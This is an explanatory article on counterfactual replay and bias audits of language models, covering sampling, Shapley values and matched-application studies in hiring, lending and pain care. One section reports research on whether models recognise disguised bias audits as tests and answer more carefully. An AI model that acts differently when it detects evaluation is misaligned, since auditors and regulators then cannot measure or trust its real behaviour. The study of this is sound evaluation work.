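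The program could instead use a sampling rule that assigns the lower part of the scale to the more probable token. That token is "refuse" with the gap, occupying the range from 0 to 0.72, and "approve" without it, occupying the range from 0 to 0.58. The refusal rates are still 72% and 42%, but the recorded number 0.31 now leads to an approval without the gap. The same is true of every number below 0.58, so removing the gap turns 81% of the refusals into approvals. Oberst and Sontag give a similar example with four outcomes and stress that no data on outcomes can distinguish such rules. The investigator has to know which rule the bank's software used, because applying the Gumbel rule to a refusal from another sampler gives a precise answer about a different program.

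Beckers objects to treating the random numbers as part of the model. If a program takes its random numbers from the clock, the answer to "what would the output have been without the gap?" could depend on whether the question assumes a Tuesday or a Wednesday, which nobody asking it has in mind. He prefers to treat each draw as truly random. The applicant's chance of approval without the gap is then the chance of approval in a fresh run on the changed file, which is 58%. This approach needs no access to the sampler and works with any hosted model.

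Beckers also argues that the Gumbel rule adds assumptions beyond stability when there are more than two outcomes. In an example he uses from other researchers, a change makes the observed outcome impossible and leaves two others with probabilities of 40% and 60%. The Gumbel rule turns these into 35% and 65%, although he sees nothing in the observation to justify the shift.

Part of the disagreement is about what the applicant is asking. She may want to know what the bank's computer would have produced that day if only the gap had been removed, which she cannot find out without the stored numbers and the actual sampling rule. If she instead wants to know her chance of approval without the gap, the second set of reruns has already measured it. An investigator who knows nothing about the sampler can still report that the gap was necessary for at least 42% of such refusals, subject to the error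 in the measured rates.

Replaying stored random numbers is harder when answers are longer. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* describes software that saves the state of the random-number generator for every token, because with only a shared seed, the random numbers no longer match token by token when the inputs differ in length. In one demonstration, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who reaches a golden island and realises that she has lost her crew and her family. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The next lines stayed the same, but Maeve was then reunited with her lost love, and the story ended happily. A loan assessment of several paragraphs could diverge from the original in the same way before the verdict.

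Reusing stored random numbers can also preserve an option's label instead of its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In a second scene the animal is a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the random numbers makes the model more likely to pick "2" again, even though the cautious choice now has a different label. The paper proposes classifying actions by meaning, for instance as cautious or bold, and carrying over the class instead.

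Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, extended the approach to an agent that configures a mobile network. They replayed the model's random numbers and estimated the network's, which let them predict data speeds with about half the error of a fresh run. The comparison favours replay almost by design, because they defined the correct answer as the result of rerunning the test network with the same random seed.

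### When two factors act together

Suppose the applicant's file also contains a missed credit-card payment. An investigator who tests the gap and the missed payment separately can make two opposite mistakes, which four versions of the file illustrate. For simplicity, we assume that each version always gets the same verdict.

| Version of the file | If either factor is enough for a refusal | If a refusal takes both |
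|---|---|---|
| Gap and missed payment | refuse | refuse |
| Gap only | refuse | approve |
| Missed payment only | refuse | approve |
| Neither | approve | approve |

If either of two factors is enough to cause a refusal, removing only one changes nothing, so testing each separately would suggest that neither matters. If a refusal requires both, removing either one reverses the decision, so each appears fully responsible and the two effects add up to 200%. To tell these cases apart, the investigator also has to run the version with neither factor.

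With decision rates too, the separate effects of two factors may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose the model refuses the original file in 72% of runs, the file without the gap in 42%, the file without the missed payment in 50%, and the file with neither in 10%. Removing only the gap lowers the refusal rate by 30 points, and removing only the missed payment lowers it by 22, which adds up to 52. Removing both lowers it by 62 points, 10 more than that sum.

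Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, are one way to divide the total. The calculation starts from the file with neither factor and adds them in every possible order. A factor's value is the average change in the refusal rate when it is added. The gap raises the rate from 10% to 50% if it is added first and from 42% to 72% if it is added second, so its value is the average of 40 and 30 points, or 35. The same calculation gives the missed payment 27 points, and the two values add up to the total of 62.

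The number of runs grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors make 1,024 versions of the file, or 51,200 runs at 50 runs per version, so software usually tries only a random sample of the orders. Shah applied Shapley values to the steps of an agent's run and checked the method on an artificial three-step case in which a failure required two particular steps to be bad. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and almost nothing for the third, and their sum was very close to the correct total of 0.91.

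This way of dividing credit is a convention, and it discards information. In the simplified cases where the verdict is certain, each factor gets half the credit for a refusal, whether either factor alone was enough to cause it or both were needed. An applicant told only about this even split could not tell whether fixing one problem would get her the loan. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make this point with two artificial systems that have the same Shapley values but respond differently when one feature changes.

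### Importance weights and smallest changes

Shapley values are also the basis of SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's prediction by giving every feature an importance weight. Fernández-Loría and colleagues report that, for one borrower, the size of the loan added about 2.5 percentage points to the estimated probability of default. Such weights usually explain a score, and a feature can change the score without changing the decision. Replay measures the effect on the decision.

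In one example, a system outputs yes for any score of at least 1. Features A and B add one point each, and feature C adds ten points for each of the other two that is present. With all three present, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C has the largest Shapley value, yet removing it never changes the decision. If A or B is present, the score is at least 1 without C, and if both are missing, the score is 0 with or without C.

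Another kind of explanation starts from the outcome and looks for a change that would reverse it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. In their example, a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 is told that they would have got it with £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would produce the other result while everything else stays the same. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without requiring the company to explain how its algorithm works.

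Replay instead starts with a factor somebody already suspects. An applicant who learns that £15,000 more in income would have secured the loan still does not know whether the gap also counted against her. Wachter and colleagues recognised that one refusal can have many such explanations and suggested giving people several. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may also be useless as advice. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack, with the explanation that it would not have warned him if he were a woman. Their search can penalise some changes more than others, so that it favours changes in daily habits over changes in sex.

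They also require that no part of an explanation be enough to reverse the decision by itself. This rule lets the search distinguish the two cases that Shapley values cannot. If either the gap or the missed payment is enough for a refusal, the only explanation contains both. If a refusal takes both, each factor is a separate explanation, and the applicant can choose which problem to fix.

When a model samples its answers, whether a change reverses the decision depends on a threshold. Closing the gap raises the chance of approval from 28% to 58%. That reverses the decision if an approval rate above 50% counts as a yes, but not if the applicant wants to be 90% sure of getting the loan. Someone has to choose the threshold before the search begins, whereas replay can measure both rates without one.

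## Audits that give language models matched applications

Researchers have used counterfactual replay most often to test whether a demographic signal, such as a name, changes a model's decisions. They usually invent the applications, as in the résumé experiments on human employers, so there is no past decision to explain. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested their company's model Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of hypothetical decision. The model favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people, and the effects were smaller when a name suggested a person's race than when the prompt stated it.

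### A hiring audit of 14 models

Gao and colleagues copied the design of the experiment on large American employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers then had fourteen models, released by eight companies between May 2023 and April 2026, assess every applicant. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a telephone interview. They set the temperature to zero and switched off written reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

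The table shows the results for five of the models. A positive gap favours white names.

| Model | Share of applicants invited | Pairs with a yes only for the white name | Pairs with a yes only for the Black name | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
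| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. These pairs add equally to both groups' invitation rates, so the gap comes from the other 1,396. In 953 of those, only the applicant with the white name was invited, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name was. The difference is 510 pairs, which makes the gap in invitation rates 2.12 percentage points.

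McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such an uneven split. If the race suggested by the name made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. That many tosses give 698 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 19, and 953 is 255 more than that. The test puts the same comparison into one number, where *b* and *c* are the two counts:

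(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The test assumes the pairs are independent, which is not quite true because four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points found among large American employers, but those employers contacted 24% of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo invited 91%. The model rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by roughly a quarter.

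None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast also favoured Black names, by about 0.4 points, but with 14 models tested, gaps of that size could be due to chance. The other four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train out bias first overcorrected and later brought models closer to neutral. They did not test this explanation, and only one model in the study dates from 2023.

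The results for gender are similar. Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs of men and women on 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, and ten of the other twelve favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 percentage points, inviting roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites an evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions that found a preference for women in nearly all of them. It also notes a contrary result and suggests the direction of the bias may depend on the wording of the task and job description.

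Answers can change with the name even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b answered differently in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences almost cancelled out. It may have responded to particular names in ways unrelated to race, or its answers may have varied by chance. Rerunning the same inputs would have helped to separate these explanations, but Gao and colleagues reported no such reruns because they assumed that a temperature of zero makes every answer repeatable. Something other than the names seems to have changed between their tests. GPT-oss-120b invited 13% of applicants in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although the prompt was the same. The paper does not explain this difference, which is far larger than any effect of a name.

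### Advice on treating pain

Clinicians in the United States give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less treatment for pain than they give white patients, a well-documented bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether language models repeat this pattern. They audited 17 models, including some from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They ran some models both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations.

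Each model read short cases, such as a patient with a kidney stone or a broken thigh bone, and rated the pain from 0 to 10. It also chose a type of painkiller or decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. Every case had eight versions of the patient, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", and others conveyed them through a name. The researchers ran each prompt several times and compared the answers for every other patient with those for a white man in the same case.

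In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models tested copied that number in 61% to 100% of their responses. A copied number would be the same for every patient and could hide a bias, so the researchers removed the ratings and described only how the patient behaved.

In the main tests, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between a white man and another patient, and no difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A non-significant result can mean there is no effect or the study was too small to find one, so they also calculated how large a difference their data could rule out. For pain ratings, they ruled out any difference of one point, which is half of what doctors usually consider clinically important. In 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest measured difference was 0.17 points.

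The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first study, which gave four models six cases, could not rule out a difference of 20 percentage points in how often they recommended a strong opioid. The 50 clinician-written cases showed that most differences in how often a model offered an opioid were smaller than 10 points.

Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction, applied within each configuration. All six favoured Black patients and appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race. The largest difference in opioid offers came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered an opioid to white men in 84% of responses and to Black men in 94%.

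Unlike Gao and colleagues, Young and Matthews measured how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same. In the version with names, one model, Ministral 3, gave different answers about strong opioids in 16% of pairs of runs with identical prompts. The figure was only slightly higher, at 19%, when the patient's identity changed.

Using more than one name for each group also prevented a false finding. Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than a white man's. Most of this difference came from one of the two white men, Greg Baker, whose average rating of 7.67 was the lowest of all 16 names. The other, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77, close to the rest of the names. A name can also suggest age, class or region, so a result based on one name per group may have little to do with race.

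Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For a white man in the clinician-written cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 in 93%. The 6% came from a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' own computer, but an uncompressed copy on a hosting company's servers recommended the high dose in 31% of responses. The serving software and the prompt's layout also differed, so the compression may not be the cause.

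### Checking that the model reads the application

If a model's output doesn't depend on the application, it won't depend on the name either. A model that approves everyone, for example, treats all groups alike but is useless for screening. The same problem affects some of the pain results. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician-written cases offered white men an opioid in at least 95% of responses, which left little room to offer one to any other group more often. An audit that finds no effect of a name therefore needs evidence that the model responds to things that ought to matter. Young and Matthews had this evidence for pain ratings, where the medical details of the case accounted for most of the variation.

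In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) included this competence check in a hiring audit. He tested 13 versions of eight free chatbot services with three invented résumés, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. The chatbots scored each résumé from 1 to 100 under 18 different names and once without a name. Grok 3 appeared neutral on the finance and human resources résumés, giving every racial and gender group the same average score.

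He then submitted the résumés, without names, for the wrong jobs. For the human resources job, Grok 3 gave 92 to the human resources résumé, 92 to the fraud résumé and 89 to the finance one. GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, gave them 83, 61 and 24. GPT-4o's average scores for the six racial and gender groups were within about two points of one another on each résumé. These similar scores are better evidence of equal treatment than Grok 3's identical scores across groups, because GPT-4o's scores clearly differed between résumés.

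Webster also sent two service-industry résumés to the finance job. One was well written, and the other was full of meaningless uses of finance terms, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 scored the first at 15 and the second at 92. Its scores therefore depended on what the résumés said, but they seem to have been based on familiar words. Grok 3 had also passed an easier check, in which all 13 versions told strong, medium and weak candidates apart for their own jobs. A competence check is most useful when the differences between résumés are small enough that a name might outweigh them.

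Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, controlled how much the candidates' qualifications differed. They wrote a résumé that met a job's requirements, then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. The model had to choose between two candidates or decline to choose. In some pairs, the candidates were equally qualified but differed in race or gender, so the right answer was to decline.

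Llama 3.3 70B looked fair on the equal pairs for software engineering jobs, declining to choose in 96% of them, but when one candidate had a single extra qualification, it picked the better candidate only about half the time or less, mostly because it still declined. GPT-5 declined in 98% of the equal pairs and picked the better candidate in 83% to 90% of the pairs that differed by one qualification. When the researchers required GPT-5 to choose, it picked equally qualified candidates of different races and genders at nearly equal rates. Most of the other models chose white men least often, which fits the direction of the gaps Gao and colleagues found in newer models.

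The competence check matters more when a model gives one-word answers, because these can hide its response to qualifications. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but its answer on whether to shortlist the candidate was yes every time for both versions. A name could likewise shift a model's assessment without changing its one-word answer.

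Gao and colleagues did not check whether their models responded to qualifications, so their four null results for race are hard to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini may have treated applicants of different races equally, or it may have responded little to anything in the applications. The data already collected might show which, because the applicants' education and work history varied from pair to pair. The significant gaps do not have this problem, since a model that ignored the applications could not have produced them.

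### From an audit to one applicant

Employers often use software that works quite differently from these tests. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a common design in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). The software turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks applicants by how closely their lists match the job's, without producing a yes-or-no answer. A 2-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's one-word answers does not predict how a name would affect such a ranking. Webster also warns that his results do not carry over to the systems companies buy for hiring. Even an employer that uses one of the audited models will usually have its own instructions and settings, and the two copies of Gemma 3 show how much the set-up can matter.

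The audits also measure averages, which can hide large differences in individual cases. Roy and colleagues tested four models with Indian surnames, some associated with constitutionally protected castes and tribes, and found no significant overall effect. But when GPT-oss-120b scored an IT worker's résumé under the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, both received 85 with the full résumé, while Nadar received 55 and Duraisamy 78 after the researchers removed two qualifications. Nadar is one of the protected surnames, but the researchers also found similar differences favoring protected surnames. They chose these examples after seeing the results, and a search through so many scores will turn up some extreme pairs by chance.

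The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues comes closer to explaining individual refusals, because it includes the model's answer to each applicant's twin. GPT-3.5-turbo turned down roughly 2,400 applicants with Black names, and in 953 of those cases it invited the twin with a white name. If the model would always give the same answer to the same application, the name caused about two in five of these refusals. If some of the differences were chance, the data show an effect of the name only for the surplus of 510, or about one in five. Either share is much higher than the minimum of one in 29 in the Boston and Chicago experiment, where employers refused most applicants whatever their name.

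Neither figure would explain why an employer's model rejected Jamal Jones. An investigator who reruns Jones's application on that employer's system should try several Black and several white names, because a difference in results between only "Jamal Jones" and "Brendan Miller" could come from a quirk of either name.

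## Experiments on the audits themselves: format, order and context

Published audits differ in audit format, meaning whether researchers ask for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking. They also differ in their models, names and applications, so comparing them cannot show how much the format matters. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) therefore gave the same 14 models the same requests in several formats.

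The requests were for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. Lukk wrote them by hand after studying 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Only the names signalled race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, or divided $10,000 among them.

In the ratings, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. In the rankings, the models placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white claimants, or one place lower in about every 15 rankings. They also placed Hispanic claimants slightly lower, though that could be chance, and showed no clear difference for Black claimants. Someone using only ratings would have concluded that the models favour minorities and missed the small penalty for Asian claimants in the rankings.

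Models divided money more equally when the comparison was obvious. A transparent prompt repeated the same request under four names, such as Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. A disguised prompt gave each name a different story, and Lukk rotated the stories so that every race had each story equally often. The typical model always gave all four claimants the same amount when the prompt was transparent, but did so only 2% of the time when it was disguised. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of this increase may be noise, because the disguised requests differed in much more than names and Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so chance differences could not cancel out.

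Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the transparent prompts as bias tests, but also notes that an equal split is correct when only the names differ. When the requests differed only in the cause of the need, such as a layoff or a drinking problem, the models rarely split the money equally. This result does not show which explanation is right, because the cause of someone's need, unlike their name, is a plausible reason to give more or less.

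### A repeat in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 invented applications in each field and put each of Lukk's 40 names in turn on every one. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each application, answered yes or no, and ranked applications in groups of four. Including follow-up tests, the study used 40,726 requests.

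The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of the three fields and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. No difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Their main test, which they chose before collecting data, was whether the effect of a Black name in hiring differed between ratings and rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the test provides little evidence on its own.

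Vohra and Ravikiran tested what their method could detect by adding disparities of known size to the triage rankings and running the usual analysis.

| Planted disparity, in standard deviations | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but only the two largest disparities are distinguishable from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 positions is roughly 0.06 standard deviations, about a quarter of the smallest disparity the method reliably found. Planting disparities also tests only the statistical analysis, not whether the models took the names as signs of race, which the researchers did not measure.

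They then added four times as many hiring rankings as they already had, and the combined sample ruled out a penalty of more than about 0.05 positions for Black applicants. This is their best evidence against a reversal in hiring, although they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. It also covers a different group from Lukk's clear ranking penalty, which fell on Asian claimants. In lending and triage, the rankings could not reliably detect a penalty as small as Lukk's for any group.

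The ratings do not rule out a small effect. Black applicants received 0.047 points more than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 more in lending, each about half of Lukk's figure. Both intervals exclude zero before the correction for 36 tests, but not after it. When the researchers ran Lukk's requests on their five models, the results were in the same direction as his but too imprecise to count as a replication.

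A difference in the instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Lukk required a strict order, but some models still gave several claimants the same rank. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, because forcing a model to order identical applications produces an arbitrary answer. They accept that requiring a strict order may have produced part of the reversal.

### Whether the models recognised the test

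Vohra and Ravikiran added a comparison that helps explain Lukk's equal splits. They gave the models one application under four names of different races, and also one application under four names of the same race and gender, with only a hobby or neighbourhood changed. The models tied the candidates every time in both cases, so the ties were not specific to race. When the applications differed in quality, the models never tied all the candidates.

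In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked it to choose the request's purpose from five options, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias". The models chose this option for every transparent comparison of races. They also chose it for 70% of the disguised comparisons and for 74% of similar prompts in which all the names came from the same group. Because those same-group prompts contained no demographic contrast, the 70% figure does not show that the models noticed one in the disguised comparisons.

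The multiple-choice question had evidently suggested the answer. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models called 89% of the transparent comparisons bias or fairness tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. The figure was also 89% for prompts that varied a hobby, so the models may have recognized the test from seeing four copies of the same application. Vohra and Ravikiran treat 2% as a lower bound and 70% as an upper bound on how often models recognize disguised audits as tests. Both figures are based on what the models said about a prompt afterwards, which may differ from what influenced their original answers.

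A change in behaviour is more direct evidence, but it can have other causes. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) measured which pronouns six open models used for people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or took the form of an instruction, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Small edits to prompts from earlier studies often changed or reversed the bias those studies had reported. This fits the idea that models behave more carefully in what looks like a bias test. However, asking for a "gendered pronoun" is also a different task from asking for a "word", and a model could respond to that difference without recognising a test.

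### The order of the candidates and the wording of the question

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions, or about one place in every nine rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The interval for the difference includes zero, so it is unclear which effect is really larger. Roy and colleagues also found that the order of two résumés affected which one a model selected.

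An audit can cancel this effect by placing every group equally often in every position, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. An employer that submits each list of candidates only once cannot cancel it this way. If its model ranked Jamal Jones last of four, an investigator should test whether his place in the list affected the ranking, as well as whether his name did.

Rewording the question had no clear effect on the racial gap in hiring ratings, but Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a large effect because the schedule for one reworded test had put more of the Black names on weaker applications. With the original instruction, applications with Black names averaged 3.20 and those with white names 3.15. With the rewording, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43. When the researchers distributed the names evenly and repeated the reworded test, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17. Each request had looked like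 a proper matched application, so the mistake was visible only in the whole set.

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, separated the effect of wording from chance. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 statements based on stereotypes, using five wordings of the same question. Across three different wordings, an average of 10.5% of the answers changed at least once. Across three identical requests, 6.3% changed, even at temperature zero. About 60% of the instability would therefore have appeared without any rewording.

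Rewording a prompt can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models judge moral dilemmas and then are given more information about one of the people involved. The added description turned the models' judgements against that person more often than in their favour in 16 of 18 combinations of six models and three new wordings. Castleman and colleagues obtained similar results from three versions of their résumé-screening prompts.

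Earlier models could be far more sensitive. Gao and Kreiss cite a 2024 study in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy on classification tasks by up to 76 percentage points. An apparently harmless clarification can still change current models' answers. Lukk's basic prompt asked models to divide the money by "funding priority". In a subset of the disguised tests, the typical model gave people whose need had an outside cause $165 more than people whose own choices had caused it. When Lukk added that priority meant who was "most deserving of support", the gap grew to $381. The added phrase supplied a criterion instead of just rewording the prompt, so there was good reason for the answers to change.

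### Ten audits of the same ten models

Companies and regulators may want to know which model is least biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) examined whether different audits give the same answer. The researchers implemented ten tests of gender bias about occupations, some published and some new, and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

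Eight of the tests detected bias. The other two ask directly about stereotypes, and the models nearly always gave a neutral answer such as "unknown" or "equal". The researchers used each of those eight tests to rank the models from least to most biased. They left out Claude Sonnet 4, which had refused to choose between job candidates based on names, so they had eight rankings of nine models.

They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks. If all eight tests agreed, the totals would run from 8, for a model that always came first, to 72, for one that always came last. If the tests had nothing in common, the totals would all lie fairly close to the average of 40. With *m* tests and *n* models, and with *S* as the sum of the squared distances from the average total, the formula is:

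*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

The result was 0.07. Eight random rankings would average about 0.12 and exceed 0.23 only 5% of the time. The tests therefore agreed no better than chance. This rules out strong agreement, but the sample is too small to rule out weak agreement.

Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, as a positive control in case the original models were too alike to rank. They also measured each test's reliability by comparing how two halves of its questions ranked the models. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for a test in which models describe imaginary people, from 0.11 to 0.22 for one that asks whether they agree with pairs of opposite statements, and from 0.04 to 0.13 for an opinion survey. Agreement between the tests stayed at chance level, with a *W* of 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone.

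Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. The control only partly supports this. Reliabilities of 0.22 and 0.13 are still very low, so noise could hide some agreement between the tests, and the researchers did not run their two most reliable tests on the weaker models.

The direction of the bias is better evidence for their conclusion. When models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they tended to choose the woman. When they described people freely or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, they leaned towards male stereotypes. In a version about social class, the models chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, yet their free descriptions still leaned mildly towards class stereotypes. An employer would therefore learn little about a model's forced choices from an audit of its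 free writing, and vice versa.

### Company details and selective hiring

An audit in the right format can still miss a gap if its prompt has too little detail. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen real résumés under different names. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. With the simple version of the prompt, four open models invited Black and white applicants to interview at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

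The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Across the settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

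Meta's description included phrases about wanting people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps. Karvonen and Marks deleted these phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. A stricter standard changes which applicants are borderline, so it could change how often a name changes the decision, as in Heckman's argument about human employers. The study did not test this explanation, which also does not account for the effect of the company details.

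Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside the open models, which represent text as long lists of numbers while processing it. They used a separate set of invented cases to find one pattern in these numbers that distinguished Black from white applicants and another that distinguished men from women. They then set both patterns to a neutral midpoint while the models processed the résumés. The names stayed in the text, but the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, which suggests that the models had been responding to race and gender rather than to quirks of individual names.

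### A null result beside small gaps

Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear racial gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions, whereas seven of the 14 models in the audit by Gao and colleagues favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3 percentage points. The difference in sample size does not fully explain these yes-or-no results. Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs of applicants per model, but Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate, a gap of 0.2 points with a margin of error of less than half a point, is about as precise as the larger study's result for GPT-3.5-turbo.

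That precision applies to only 12 applications. Each of the five models judged every application under ten Black and ten white names, which makes 600 decisions per group, so a gap of 0.2 points is a difference of about one decision. The models seem to have made the same decision on almost every application whatever the name. If the 12 were mostly clear acceptances or clear refusals, the names had little chance to change the decision. Gao and colleagues used thousands of varied applications, so they probably had many more borderline cases. In their audit, the two applicants received different decisions in 2% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model.

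Low sensitivity better explains the ratings and rankings. If a model accepts half of all applicants, a gap of 1 percentage point is only 0.02 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect effects down to about 0.05 standard deviations in the hiring ratings and 0.22 in the original hiring rankings.

The choice of models may also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly tested newer ones, and their main results are averages over five models, which can hide a gap in one of them. But both studies included Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by about 1 point, and Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings showed a slight difference in the same direction, with an interval that just reaches zero.

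The prompts also differed. Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a hiring manager and gave it the employer's name, the job title and the location, while Vohra and Ravikiran gave a short instruction to decide whether to shortlist the application. Karvonen and Marks showed that company details can make a gap appear, so this may be part of the explanation. To test this, someone would have to run the same applications through the same models with both prompts.

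### What to vary in a replay

An investigator explaining Jones's rejection should start with the format, order and company instructions in the record, because the model made its decision under those conditions. If the name affects the decision under those conditions, a null result from a differently worded audit does not refute that finding. A regulator checking whether the employer's system treats applicants fairly in general has to vary the conditions, since the next vacancy may have a different description, a longer list of candidates or a stricter standard.

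Testing more conditions need not require more runs. Gan and colleagues compared ways of spending 200 answers per model to estimate its average bias score over 360 prompts. The average error was 10.63 percentage points when all 200 answers came from one prompt, and 1.86 when they were spread at random over all the prompts and statements. An auditor can likewise spread the runs over several names per group, applications of different strength, every position in the list, and the formats and job descriptions that the employer uses. The audit should also report the results for each condition separately, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

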